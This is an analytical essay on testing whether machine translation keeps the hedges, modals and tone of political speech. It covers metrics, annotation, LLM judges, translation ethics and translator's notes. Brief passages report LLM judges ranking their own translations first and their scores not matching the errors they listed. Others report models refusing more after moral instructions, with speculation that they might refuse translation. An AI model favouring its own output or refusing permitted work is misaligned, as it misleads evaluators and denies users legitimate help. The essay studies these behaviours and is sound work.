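CometKiwi nearly always gave a translation a lower score when its modal was changed, and modality was far from its weakest category. But the drop in score was only about a third as large as for an omission. An editor checking a real translation has no corrected version to compare it with, and the score also reflects word order, fluency and everything else in the sentence. A smooth translation with the wrong modal could easily outscore a clumsy one with the right modal. The test covers only one language pair and general texts.

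Metrics look worse in less controlled tests. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) compares metrics with human judgments by hand and finds that the metrics handle obvious inventions and reversed meanings well. However, they often score a sentence too high when a single key word is wrong, because nearly everything else in it is correct, and they are also weak on register. *VakyArth* (2026) compares three metrics with native speakers' ratings of 416 translations in four Indian languages and finds that the metrics miss subtle errors in what a speaker implies.

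*When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026) found that xCOMET scores for translated social media posts rose from 0.568 to 0.743 as the errors became more severe. It attributes this to literal translations that stay close to the source's words. Translating a diplomat's "I'm afraid we cannot sign" as "J'ai peur que nous ne puissions pas signer" is an error of this kind. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, instructions about audience and tone raised the scores that a language model gave the translations but lowered xCOMET scores by 0.014 to 0.049. A developer who chose systems by xCOMET alone might therefore reject the one that handles tone better.

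Negation is less of a problem for translation itself. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) treats standard metrics as unreliable on this point, so it uses a language model to label each translated main clause as affirmative or negated. The translation models preserved negation accurately, though slightly less often than affirmation. Asking directly about one property in this way is a better way to test hedges than using a general quality score.

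Paired sentences can test translators as well as metrics. A tester could give a system "Nous réexaminerons notre participation", "Nous pourrions réexaminer notre participation" and "Nous devrons réexaminer notre participation" ("will", "could" and "will have to") and check that the English versions differ in the same way. This exposes a system that writes "will" for all three. A system could still pass but lose the same hedge in a long, angry paragraph, because test sentences are usually short and tidy.

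### Marking errors by severity

In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), people mark each error in a translation and give it a category, such as mistranslation or awkward style, and a severity. Under a common weighting, a minor error counts for one point and a major one for five. Unlike a single score, the marked errors show where the translation went wrong.

The standard error categories don't record whether a translation strengthens or weakens the original, so "will" for "might" and "might" for "will" are both simply mistranslations. Severity is also a matter of judgment. In *AskQE*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) class a change from "small" to "very small" as minor, which is reasonable for the health information they study. In an ultimatum, changing "serious consequences" to "very serious consequences" might not be minor. A study in the *Proceedings of the 26th Annual Conference of the European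 Association for Machine Translation* (2026) suggests that much of the disagreement between annotators comes from different but internally consistent ideas of severity, rather than from difficult examples. Annotators of political speech therefore need their own written rule, for instance that any change a foreign ministry might act on is major.

Programs can now mark errors in the MQM style, but they only partly agree with experts. The most careful recent comparison of the two is *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, Association for Computational Linguistics, 2026). Professional linguists marked errors in 225 exam-style questions that DeepL had translated from English into nine languages. In one question, DeepL had translated the moral judgment "Wrong" into French as "Faux", which means factually false.

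Four language models and xCOMET then marked the same translations. The F1 score below combines the share of the experts' marks that a program found with the share of the program's marks that matched an expert's. A perfect score is 1.

| Program | F1 | Share of expert marks found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.55 | 44% |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.28 | 32% |
| Mistral-Large | 0.23 | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.15 | 9% |
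| LLaMA-4 | 0.13 | 8% |

Even GPT-5.2 missed more than half of what the experts marked. Thellmann and colleagues inspected some of the results by hand and noticed that it sometimes overlooked subtle differences in meaning. Its F1 ranged from 0.34 to 0.78 across the languages. Each language had only one expert, so the study can't show how well a second expert would have done, and two linguists might have marked different passages. The weaker programs more often mistook an oddity in the source for a translation error. With political speech, such a program might flag a minister's awkward hedge as a mistake and recommend a smoother, firmer version.

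### Counting markers and detecting stance

The easiest way to measure hedging is to count hedge words. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a typical version of this method, though for a different purpose. Its list of hedges includes "might", "could", "may", "perhaps", "probably" and any word starting with "seem" or "appear". A second list contains boosters, words like "clearly" and "definitely" that make a claim firmer. The program matches only whole words, so it doesn't find "may" inside "maybe", and it ignores a hedge or booster if a word like "not" appears within the three words before it.

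Counting hedges catches the change from "might" to "will", because the count drops from one to zero. It misses a change from "might" to "probably", since both are hedges. A program that ignores capital letters would also count two hedges in "The troops may leave in May". Comparing counts across languages is harder, because French lists of hedges are unlikely to include "être amenés à".

More advanced programs try to label what each marker does. In *PolicyKG* (2026), a language model sorted the rules in institutional policies into types and labelled 22 of 75 permissions as obligations. The paper attributes these errors to the two meanings of "may", possibility and permission, but this does not obviously explain why a permission would be labelled an obligation. A test that relied on these labels would report changes in strength that the translator did not make.

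Political scientists were automating this kind of analysis before chatbots became common. In 2022, Gupta and colleagues trained the language model RoBERTa on FactBank's expert labels to identify who in a sentence believes what, and how firmly. They applied it to 370 books by American political figures and commentators. Such systems were less accurate on intermediate degrees of certainty, the distinctions that a lost hedge affects. An earlier neural model, which theirs outperformed overall, scored 85.2 out of 100 on events that a source considered certain, but only 58.2 on probable events and 61.3 on possible ones. Their 2022 model was built for English, so it could compare a machine translation with an official English version but not with the French.

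It is also unsafe to assume that a translation has kept its meaning because a political classifier still works on it. In a 2025 study, Osorio and colleagues used four tools to translate 11,326 sentences from UN Security Council documents in English, Arabic and Spanish. They then used ConfliBERT, a model specialised in political conflict, to sort the sentences into categories such as verbal conflict and verbal cooperation. On the five-way task, the best machine-translated text gave slightly better results than the UN's own text in all three languages, for instance 0.680 against 0.672 in Arabic, perhaps because of the narrower vocabulary mentioned earlier.

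General quality scores poorly predicted which tool would do best. The classifier could also label a sentence correctly even when the translation had turned a hint into a threat or a threat into a hint, because both can count as verbal conflict.

### Separate ratings and entailment

Two groups of people can also rate how committed the minister sounds, one reading only the French and the other only the English. This is the only method here that measures the effect on actual readers, so it could detect a hedge whose translation is literally correct but sounds weaker to English readers. But the two groups may use the scale differently, as Japanese readers did when rating confident phrases in the study by Terranova and colleagues. Having the English readers also rate a careful human translation would help separate the translator's effect from the readers' habits.

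Scoring each text separately also tends to be too coarse. Belem and colleagues tested older automatic scorers that rate one text at a time and found that almost all the scores were high, which made it hard to tell moderately certain texts from very certain ones. They therefore had their judge compare two texts directly.

Testing whether each version entails the other can show which is stronger. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. "We will reconsider our participation" entails "It is possible that we will reconsider our participation", but the second does not entail the first, so the first is stronger.

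| Does the source entail the translation? | Does the translation entail the source? | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Same strength |
| No | Yes | Strengthened, or something added |
| Yes | No | Weakened, or something left out |
| No | No | Different content |

The method works well for modals, but it doesn't distinguish an added date from added certainty. Hearsay falls into the last row, because "The minister has resigned" and "The minister has reportedly resigned" don't strictly entail each other. The method also mostly misses differences in politeness, since a courteous ultimatum and a rude one can make the same demand.

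*AskQE* uses entailment in a more limited way. A language model extracts facts from the source, a classifier discards those that the source doesn't support, and another model writes questions about the rest. The program then answers the questions twice, once from the source and once from the translation after it has been translated back into the source language. Different answers suggest an error. Whether this method detects a change in certainty depends on the questions. "What might France reconsider?" gets the answer "its participation" whether the translation says "might" or "will", whereas "Is a French review certain?" would reveal the change. Ki and colleagues did not design their tool for modality, but anyone adapting it could require a question about certainty for every claim.

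### How back-translation hides a lost hedge

Back-translation, the round trip described earlier, also lets ordinary users check a translation into a language they can't read, and it catches many gross errors. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), researchers translated passages from Pali, an ancient Indian language, into English and back. Reviewing the 20% of passages that had changed most would have caught 67.1% of the major errors. They had deliberately filled the sample with risky passages, so the method would probably do less well on ordinary text.

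A back-translation that matches the original is weaker evidence than one that doesn't, because the second translation can repair an error in the first. English writers often render the French "Le ministre aurait démissionné" ("The minister has reportedly resigned") as "The minister has resigned". A model trained on such pairs also learns that "has resigned" sometimes corresponds to "aurait démissionné", so it may restore the conditional when it translates the English back into French. The press officer in Paris would then see the original sentence and could miss that readers in London are seeing a rumour reported as fact.

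An ambiguous word can also hide an error from back-translation. If "Le ministre devrait signer vendredi" is a forecast and a system writes "The minister ought to sign on Friday", it has turned the forecast into an obligation, but the natural French translation is again "devrait". Back-translation can also cause a false alarm when a correct "might" loses its force only in the translation back.

*INVAR-Agri* (2026) reviews earlier research on back-translation and reports mixed results. Back-translation helped physicians catch a critical error in a medication instruction more often than automatic quality estimates did. But in a study with 52 users, it raised their confidence in their translations without improving the translations. Using a different system to translate back into the original language may help, since the same model is likely to repeat its own associations. The benchmark *M-GATE*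 uses one model for both directions, so its scores can't show which of the two translations caused a change.

### Language models as judges

A language model can do most of these jobs, including marking errors, labeling modality and comparing the strength of two sentences, and it can explain its answer. Belem and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini to compare pairs of English texts on a five-point scale. They ran each comparison twice, with the order reversed, and counted a tie if the two answers pointed in opposite directions. The model's ratings correlated at 0.47 with the consensus of human readers, while an average individual reader's ratings correlated at 0.34 with the consensus of the other readers. This is encouraging, though only for English.

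Language models tend to favor their own output when they judge translations. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 wrote test texts, translated them and ranked the results. Each model ranked itself first. The bias persisted when people had written the source texts. The tests used languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. The bias was hard to measure in languages where all three models translate well, so it may be smaller for French.

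A judge can share a translator's bias even without recognizing its own writing. If a model writes "will" because that wording is common in its training data, the same wording will seem natural when the model judges it. If it misreads "devrait" as advice when translating, it will probably misread it again when judging. Models from different companies have learned from much of the same text and from similar human preferences, so a judge from another company isn't fully independent either. When two judges agree, they may both be right or may share a bias toward firm wording.

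*MITRA-Swarm* (2026) reports that on 96.4% of items, a judge's total score did not match the errors it had listed, with an average gap of 16 points. The researchers recalculated the totals, and anyone using such a judge should do the same. *Creativity Bias* (Gerrits, van Noord and Guerberof Arenas, 2026) found that judges of literary translation favored machine output and penalized creative solutions by professionals. A diplomatic translator who restructures a sentence to preserve a hint could lose points for the same reason.

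### A test for quoted political speech

No method above is good enough alone, so the best available test still relies on bilingual people. The design below is for French to English and would work for other language pairs.

The team collects French sentences that news agencies have quoted from politicians, because journalists don't pick quotations at random. It draws 200 of these at random, then another 200 from those that contain a hedge, a modal, hearsay or a polite request. The first group shows how often translation changes quoted speech, and the second provides enough sentences with these features to study. The team takes no more than three sentences from any speech. It uses recent speeches because a model may have memorised official translations of older ones.

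Two language models, a dedicated translation system and a professional translator each translate all 400 sentences, given the same surrounding text, for a total of 1,600 translations. The professional's work is the baseline.

Three bilingual raters with experience of political language compare every translation with its source. They don't know who or what produced each translation, see the translations in random order, and never see the same French sentence twice in one session. At a minute each, the 4,800 ratings would take about 80 hours. The team also plants some errors among the translations, such as "will" for "pourrions", to check that the raters are paying attention.

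Raters use a five-point scale of commitment. The examples below are possible translations of the minister's sentence.

| Rating | Commitment compared with the French | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | Clearly weaker | "We cannot entirely rule out reconsidering our participation one day." |
| −1 | Slightly weaker | "We might conceivably be led to reconsider our participation." |
| 0 | About the same | "We might be led to reconsider our participation." |
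| +1 | Slightly stronger | "We may have to reconsider our participation." |
| +2 | Clearly stronger | "We will reconsider our participation." |

Politeness needs its own scale, and a separate box lets raters record that the French had two readings and the English has only one.

The team then measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. Researchers often treat values below 0.667 as too low even for tentative conclusions. Belem and colleagues got only about 0.25 from English readers recruited online, so raters need to practice on sample sentences and discuss their differences before the real test. If alpha stays low, the team should add raters and avoid firm claims about individual sentences.

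Each translation's result is the median of its three ratings. The report should list strengthening and weakening separately, as in these invented results for the 200 delicate sentences.

| Translator | Strengthened | Weakened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language model A | 36 (18%) | 12 (6%) |
| Language model B | 24 (12%) | 24 (12%) |
| Professional | 8 (4%) | 10 (5%) |

Model B's changes would cancel out in an average rating, as in the earlier stance example, and McNemar's test would flag only model A. The 18% has a margin of error of about five points, or somewhat more because sentences from the same speech resemble each other. Ratings of +2 and −2 should be counted separately from smaller ones, since a slight change may be a matter of taste but a clear one could mislead an embassy.

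The team can also use these ratings to check a judge model. If the model's answers match the raters' about as closely as the raters' answers match each other, for both weakened and strengthened sentences, the team could use it on thousands more quotations and have people recheck a sample.

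## Whether a model should follow the wording, the intention or the likely effect

Raters can agree that a translation is weaker than its source and still disagree about whether that is a fault. That depends on what a translation should do, which translation scholars have never settled. Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues (2025) describe several approaches in *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation*. Peter Newmark wanted translators to always represent the original's precise meaning and form. Justa Holz-Mänttäri thought they should serve whoever requested the translation, even if that meant changing the text. An approach associated with Douglas Robinson puts social justice first, which can mean refusing to translate.

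The person who requests a translation of political speech is usually not the speaker, so serving the requester may mean misrepresenting the speaker. It is therefore easier to ask first whether a model should follow the speaker's wording, the speaker's intention or the likely effect on the people concerned, and then who may request a different approach.

### The case for each

Bilingual readers can check whether a translation has dropped "peut-être" ("perhaps"), but they can't check a model's guess about a minister's motives. Close wording also leaves interpretation to readers, who may know more than the model if, for example, they are officials familiar with a ministry's stock phrases. But the closest words sometimes have a different meaning. A literal translation of a diplomat's "I'm afraid we cannot sign" could express fear instead of polite regret.

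The argument for following intention is that speakers use words to convey a message, and a translation that matches the words is of little use if foreign readers get a different message from the one listeners at home got. But a model has only the text and perhaps some context, and politicians often have reasons to hide what they intend. They may also intend different things for different audiences, as Suzuki perhaps did with "mokusatsu".

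The case for weighing effects is that translating is an act like any other. A translator who expects a sentence to start a riot bears some responsibility for it, even if the translation is accurate. Asscher and Musolesi (2026), in *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*, quote the translation scholar Andrew Chesterman's view that "any professional ethic must be subservient to more general or universal ethics". They also cite Anthony Pym, who wants an ethics specific to translation that takes no position on whose cause is right. The practical objection to Chesterman's view is that effects are hard to predict. Softening a threat might prevent a panic, or it might persuade people to stay in a city they should leave.

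### A threat, an insult and a vague promise

The French sentences below are invented, and so are the translations.

| French | Closest wording | Intention | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Si ces exercices continuent, nous en tirerons toutes les conséquences." | "If these exercises continue, we will draw all the consequences." | "If these exercises continue, we will act accordingly." | "If these exercises continue, we will review the situation." |
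| "Ce ministre est un guignol." | "This minister is a puppet." | "This minister is a clown." | "This minister is not up to the job." |
| "Nous serons aux côtés de nos alliés le moment venu." | "We will be at our allies' side when the time comes." | The same, or "We will fight alongside our allies." | "We will defend our allies", or "Our allies have our political support." |

The threat uses a French stock phrase for acting on something without naming the action. A word-for-word translation is clumsy in English and sounds almost academic. "We will act accordingly" is about as firm and as unspecific as the French, while "we will retaliate" would be a guess about what that action is. A calmer translation might appeal to someone who fears escalation, but it could lead the government running the exercises to miss the warning and carry on.

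A French speaker who calls a minister a "guignol", after the character in a traditional puppet show, means that the minister is ridiculous. The closest English word, "puppet", adds the accusation that somebody else controls the minister. "Clown" is clearly better. "Not up to the job" is milder, but it hides the speaker's rudeness, which may be why people want to read the sentence.

If the speaker made the promise vague on purpose, following the wording and following the intention lead to the same translation. A model that tries to resolve the vagueness could turn it into a promise of soldiers. Two translators who weigh the likely effect could choose different words, even though both could say they were trying to save lives. One who wants to deter an attacker would choose "defend", and one who worries that the allies will count on help that never comes would choose "political support".

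A translation should convey what the speaker openly conveys, not what the speaker privately plans. The English for "guignol" should include the sense of "clown" because any competent French listener hears it, but the English for the promise shouldn't say whether soldiers will come, because no listener can tell that from the original. A sensible default is therefore to keep the wording unless its ordinary meaning in context requires something else. Likely effects then matter to whether and where someone publishes the translation, but not to its content. Some sentences will remain difficult, such as "We will bury you", which Communists and Western ambassadors in the same room could reasonably have understood differently.

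### ETHICA-MT

*ETHICA-MT* (Asscher, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tests which ethical approach language models take when they translate. The approaches are drawn from translation studies. According to Asscher and Musolesi, that field's competing priorities include faithfulness to the source, the client's needs, long-term cooperation between cultures and making cultural differences visible. The benchmark covers six languages and consists of scenarios in which such approaches conflict. A sentence like "The summit opens on Monday" would be translated the same way under any of them, so it would reveal little about which one a model follows.

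The models mostly defaulted to "faithful representation" of the source text. This default is good for an embassy, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model can still translate "might" as "will".

When the researchers specified another ethical approach, the models differed in how well they put it ahead of the other approaches. A newsroom that tells a model to simplify a speech for children therefore can't assume that every model will simplify it equally. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports differences outside translation too. On Philosophy Bench, a set of ethical dilemmas, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its approach the most when instructed to. It also refused more often after any moral instruction. If translation works similarly, a request to "consider the people this speech could harm" might lead a model to refuse to translate the speech.

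Asscher and colleagues point out that scoring such behaviour is hard for both programs and people. Asscher and Musolesi explain that even raters who all value faithfulness may disagree about which features of a text a translation should be faithful to. For example, "puppet" is faithful to the dictionary, while "clown" is faithful to how people talk. Benchmark designers must also decide on the right balance between competing principles, which is partly subjective. Sharkey (2025), in *Translation and Ideology in the Age of AI*, suggests that judging the ethical and political positions in AI output may become a large part of human translators' work.

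One scenario also reveals little about which speech a model will translate and which it will refuse. Asscher and Musolesi recommend testing with series of similar cases. A tester could take a speech that calls a minority a burden and write versions that call them vermin, urge listeners to drive them out, and name a street and an hour. Two models might both translate the mildest version and refuse the most extreme, yet treat the other two differently. The tester also can't tell from the output alone why a model chose a translation. "Not up to the job" could come from concern for the minister, a safety filter or a poor grasp of French slang.

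A developer who dislikes the result can try to change it. Asscher and Musolesi propose training the model to maximise

R = αR_prof − βD_KL(π‖π_ref)

Here R_prof rewards output that fits the chosen professional ethic, and D_KL measures how far the new model's probabilities (π) have moved from the old model's (π_ref). The weights α and β set how much each part counts.

Suppose the old model translates "guignol" as "clown" with a probability of 0.7 and uses the polite version otherwise, and R_prof is the probability of "clown". Raising that probability to 0.9 adds 0.2 to the reward, and D_KL is 0.116. With both weights at 1, the gain exceeds the penalty. With β at 3, the penalty is 0.349 and outweighs the gain. The same formula could equally be used to train a model to prefer the polite version, so a developer can't use it to decide which ethic to choose.

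### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Its clearest rules about transforming a user's text cover what a model may translate, not how closely it should follow the source. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 edition allowed models to transform restricted material that a user supplied, such as sensitive personal data, but barred transformations of sexual content involving minors. Techyes gives translating a sentence about drugs from English as an example of what the company allowed. OpenAI has since reorganised the Spec, so these rules are better evidence of the company's general approach than of the Spec's current wording.

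The current edition of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists faithfulness to human intent first among five values. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company criticises both purely literal obedience and "a model that privately decides what someone 'really' wants". That "someone" is mainly the person giving instructions, not a politician whose speech that person has pasted in. So this value doesn't by itself require a model to put a speaker's intention above the speaker's wording.

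OpenAI gives the example of a user who may later regret an angry email. The model can raise the possibility, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as the user's decision. Similarly, a model helping a press officer translate a minister's angry statement would keep the tone at full strength and warn separately about how it will sound abroad.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the value of honesty includes being truthful about what the model does, and that the value of care includes following relevant professional norms. A model that softens a speech and presents the result as a faithful translation isn't truthful about what it did. AUSIT's ban on softening looks like one of those professional norms. Both points are inferences from general principles, which OpenAI could interpret differently.

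Anthropic's equivalent for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". This applies to what the user asks for, not to a speech the user wants translated, and the document's list of what users need from a response doesn't mention translation. Two of its examples carry over fairly well, though. Someone who asks for an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its substance changed, and the same is surely true of someone who asks for a translation. When Claude fixes one bug in a program, it should point out others without necessarily fixing them. Similarly, if a minister quotes the wrong unemployment figure, Claude could mention the error to the user but leave the figure unchanged in the translation.

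Neither document guarantees that a model will behave as described. OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), and Askell and colleagues acknowledge something similar about Claude.

### Reporting somebody else's confidence

A minister who says "Inflation is definitely beaten" while privately doubting it is being dishonest, but an interpreter can translate the sentence honestly, whatever their own view of inflation. The interpreter claims only that the minister said this, and with this much certainty.

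Honesty therefore requires a model to match its wording to its own confidence when it answers a question, and to the speaker's when it translates. If a politician says inflation is "definitely" beaten and the model puts the chance of that at 20%, it should express doubt in its own answer but keep the "definitely" in its translation.

Correcting a speaker who is too cautious is just as misleading. Suppose a health minister says, "Il se peut que le tabac soit nocif" ("It may be that tobacco is harmful"). Translating this as "Tobacco is harmful" makes the sentence truer but hides the fact that the minister wouldn't say so. The models that Belem and colleagues tested on scientific claims showed no sign of making such corrections, though political speech may be different.

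A model may also be unable to determine which meaning to translate. If it can't tell whether "Le ministre devrait signer vendredi" is a forecast or advice, translating it as "The minister may sign on Friday" is a poor solution, because readers will attribute the uncertainty to the speaker.

Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, mentions Anthropic's category of "performative assertions", such as those of someone playing devil's advocate or a character. Translation seems to fit this category because the words don't express the model's own views and the user knows it. But a translator has to keep to what a real person said, unlike a devil's advocate, who can say whatever helps the argument. The model still makes an implied claim of its own about what the speaker said, and that claim should be true.

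### False and hateful claims

A faithful translation of a lie or a slur gives it new readers. How much this matters depends on how the translation is used. Carpuat and colleagues distinguish between translating to understand a text and translating to distribute one. An analyst studying a hateful speech needs the translation to preserve the hatred, and hardly anyone else will see it. A platform that automatically translates the same speech for millions of people helps spread it.

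Even then, softening is a bad remedy, because the claim still spreads and the speaker looks more reasonable. Readers who would have been disgusted by "These people are vermin" may be persuaded by "These people cause problems". Softening also misquotes the speaker, which an open refusal to translate does not.

GDELT Project's *Discrimination, Bias & Western Utopia In LLM-Based Machine Translation* argues that refusals to translate increase the harms they are meant to reduce. That is probably too sweeping, but it is convincing for the speech that names a street and an hour, because the police and the people under threat most need to understand it. A platform could keep such a post out of automatic feeds and still translate it for a reader who asks. For a false claim, it could put a correction beside the translation, where readers can tell it apart from the minister's words.

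### Who may ask for something else

Professional translators usually work from a brief that states the translation's purpose, its readers and where it will appear. Carpuat and colleagues cite an estimate that 99.97% of people who use machine translation are not professional translators, and many of them don't know that a brief matters. In most cases, therefore, the model follows its default. A faithful default has the advantage that anyone can simplify or soften the translation later, but a minister's "perhaps" can't be recovered from a translation that omits it.

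Speakers often have no say in how a model translates their speeches. OpenAI lets developers direct an application within OpenAI's limits, and users direct the model within the developers' limits. Askell and colleagues distinguish people who can instruct Claude from third parties, whose interests it should only take into account. A foreign minister whose speech somebody pastes into a chatbot is a third party. *Translation and data ethics* (Moorkens and Jannet, 2026) notes that the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, lets authors object to presentations of their work that may damage their reputation. But the treaty also lets countries exclude political speeches from protection.

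Speakers have much more freedom when their own office commissions the translation. If the office chooses milder English, that English becomes a separate statement, as the two governments' wordings of "very sorry" did. The office should call it an English version rather than a translation, so that foreign readers know it may differ from the original.

A reader who asks for a simple summary for private use deceives nobody, but forwarding it may mislead others, so the summary should include a note that it is simplified. A newsroom can also simplify in its own words, but readers expect anything in quotation marks to be as strong as the original. It can write that the minister suggested France may review its role, but presenting "France may review its role" as a direct quotation would misquote the minister.

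Moorkens and Jannet consider it uncontroversial that people are responsible for misleading material they produce with AI, even if they don't edit it, provided they could have. An editor meets that condition, but someone whose post a platform translates automatically, with no chance to edit the result, does not. Platforms have the weakest case for softening a post, because often neither the writer nor the reader requested a translation. Little in European law targets this directly. Moorkens and Jannet report that the EU's AI Act doesn't treat translation models as high-risk, and that a proposed directive on liability for AI was withdrawn.

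A softened translation needs a label that describes the changes, such as "Shortened and simplified, with insults removed." If the label is only "Translated by AI," readers will assume that the software tried to keep the meaning. Carpuat and colleagues cite evidence that people judge identical translations differently depending on whether the label names a machine or a human. A general AI label might therefore make readers distrust a faithful translation while leaving them unaware that another has been toned down. A link to a full translation would make the more specific label even more useful to readers who can't read the original.

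## How a model can flag what it could not carry over

Even a translation meant to be faithful sometimes loses a meaning or has to choose one reading of an uncertain passage. What the reader needs to know then depends on where the uncertainty came from.

Sometimes the original speech is itself ambiguous. "Le ministre a dit à l'ambassadeur que sa proposition avait été rejetée" doesn't make clear whose proposal was rejected. If both are men, "The minister told the ambassador that his proposal had been rejected" keeps the ambiguity, so the translation needs no warning. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) discusses a similar sentence and argues that a faithful translation should keep a genuine ambiguity if the target language can do so naturally.

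In other cases the target language requires a choice the speaker never made. If an American president tells a rival, "You know what I want," a French translator has to choose between "tu" and "vous".

The model may also be unable to determine what the source means. In live audio, "Nous avons signé" ("We have signed") sounds much like "Nous allons signer" ("We are going to sign"), so the model may not be able to distinguish them even when everyone in the room understood the minister.

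| Source of the doubt | Translation | Suitable warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The speaker | "The minister told the ambassador that his proposal had been rejected." | None, because the English is equally unclear |
| The target language | "Vous savez ce que je veux." | The English "you" doesn't show whether the president would say "tu" or "vous" |
| The model | "We have signed." | Audio unclear, possibly "We are going to sign" |

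*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) similarly divides uncertainty in language models in general by whether it comes from the input, the output or the model. It notes that clarification can reduce uncertainty from an ambiguous input.

If the model wrote "We have perhaps signed" to mark its own uncertainty, readers would think the minister was unsure. They also couldn't tell this "perhaps" from one that translated the minister's own "peut-être" in the next sentence. The model should therefore put its uncertainty in a translator's note, a short remark kept apart from the translation.

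### Translating the same sentence many times

One way to detect doubt is to have a model translate a sentence repeatedly and check whether the results differ in meaning. Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, had Qwen models translate Chinese sentences into English 50 times each. Another program grouped the translations that meant the same thing. The researchers then calculated the semantic entropy, a measure of how widely the translations spread across the groups:

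Ent = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of translations in group i. If all 50 translations mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. With natural logarithms, it is 0.10 if one translation differs from the other 49, and 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings.

The result depends heavily on how the translations are grouped. Standard tools struggled with differences as small as the one between "fully enclosed space" and "all enclosed space", so Mo and colleagues trained their own tool on 200,000 pairs of translations labelled by GPT-4.1. A tool for political speech would have to put "may" and "will" in different groups.

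On average, every model's translations varied more for ambiguous sentences than for clear ones. But training models to follow instructions removed most of the variation. The table shows how two models translated a phrase that can mean either "the cat that protects its owner" or "protect the owner's cat". The remaining translations were poor or had other meanings.

| Model | "The cat that protects its owner" | "Protect the owner's cat" |
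| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 8B, before instruction training | 36% | 46% |
| Qwen3 8B, after | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 14B, before | 4% | 86% |
| Qwen3 14B, after | 0% | 100% |

After instruction training, each of the two models was perfectly consistent, but they contradicted each other. Sampling only one would have revealed no ambiguity, so it helps to compare several models. Carpuat and colleagues report that some users already consult more than one translation tool and understand the text better as a result.

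Translating a sentence repeatedly can also fail to reveal that the system had to choose a meaning the original left open. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025) drew 128 translations per sentence from dedicated translation systems. The English sentences mentioned people such as "the mechanic", whose gender the systems had to choose in French, Spanish, Russian and Ukrainian. When one sentence referred to the mechanic as "they", an unbiased system would have used masculine and feminine forms about equally often, but the standard OPUS-MT models used only masculine nouns in all four languages. For French and Spanish, every system's translations varied less on average when the gender was unclear than when it was clear.

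A system with a similar habit could write "vous" 128 times out of 128 and never trigger a warning. A fixed rule would be safer for the choice between "tu" and "vous", because developers know it will arise.

### Finding where the doubt came from

When translations vary, the variation alone doesn't show why. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) criticises common uncertainty measures for not distinguishing ambiguous input from gaps in the model's knowledge. *Why Don't You Know?* cites research in which such measures did little better than chance when the uncertainty was inherent in the task.

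Some newer methods clarify the input and check whether the translations still vary. For example, "Le ministre devrait signer vendredi" can be a forecast or advice. A model could first paraphrase each reading in unambiguous French, such as "Le ministre signera probablement vendredi" ("will probably sign") and "Le ministre ferait bien de signer vendredi" ("would do well to sign"), then translate each paraphrase several times. If the translations of each paraphrase agree, the original sentence's ambiguity caused the variation. If they still vary, the model may not understand the sentence, or English may lack a close equivalent. This method takes several extra requests per sentence and can't show whether the speaker was ambiguous on purpose.

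Asking a model whether a sentence is ambiguous takes less computation but is unreliable. Mo and colleagues asked 12 models this about 5,712 Chinese sentences and phrases. Ten of the models scored below the 57.7% accuracy they would have achieved by always answering "no". Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the answers more balanced, but often less accurate overall.

The reasoning of one model, Qwen3 32B, went wrong in three ways. Sometimes it missed the second reading. Sometimes it looked for ambiguity in the wrong place, for example by labelling "scientific evidence" ambiguous because people interpret it differently. A model that reasons this way about political speech could attach a note to every mention of democracy. In other cases, it listed both correct readings but dismissed one as less natural and answered that the sentence was unambiguous. A prompt that asks for the competing readings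 instead of a verdict on ambiguity would at least preserve the readings the model listed.

Quality estimation with a program like CometKiwi is better suited to catching misreadings than lost ambiguity. A translation that keeps only one legitimate reading can be accurate and fluent, so there is no obvious reason for it to score badly. In the Chinese test, instruction training raised the average CometKiwi score of every model tested both before and after it, even as the second readings disappeared. Part of the increase was probably deserved, since the models also produced fewer poor translations.

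### How prompts and scoring suppress warnings

People may tell a model to leave out a warning it would otherwise give. In their study of the European Parliament, Lerner and Yvon first gave the models a source sentence and the name of the target language. Gemma 3 4B responded with several options that had "slightly different nuances" and labelled one the most straightforward. The researchers treated this as chatbot boilerplate and changed Gemma's prompt to request only the translation, without explanations or commentary.

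They had a practical reason, because BLEU and COMET are designed to score a translation and not the remarks around it. Suppose a model translates the French minister's sentence exactly as the reference does, "We might be led to reconsider our participation", and adds a 20-word note. If the program scores the note along with the translation, BLEU drops from 100 to 27. A translation with "will" instead of "might" and no note gets 75. A developer who selected models by this score would favor those that leave out notes. A company that displays translations under social media posts also has an obvious reason to ask for the translation only.

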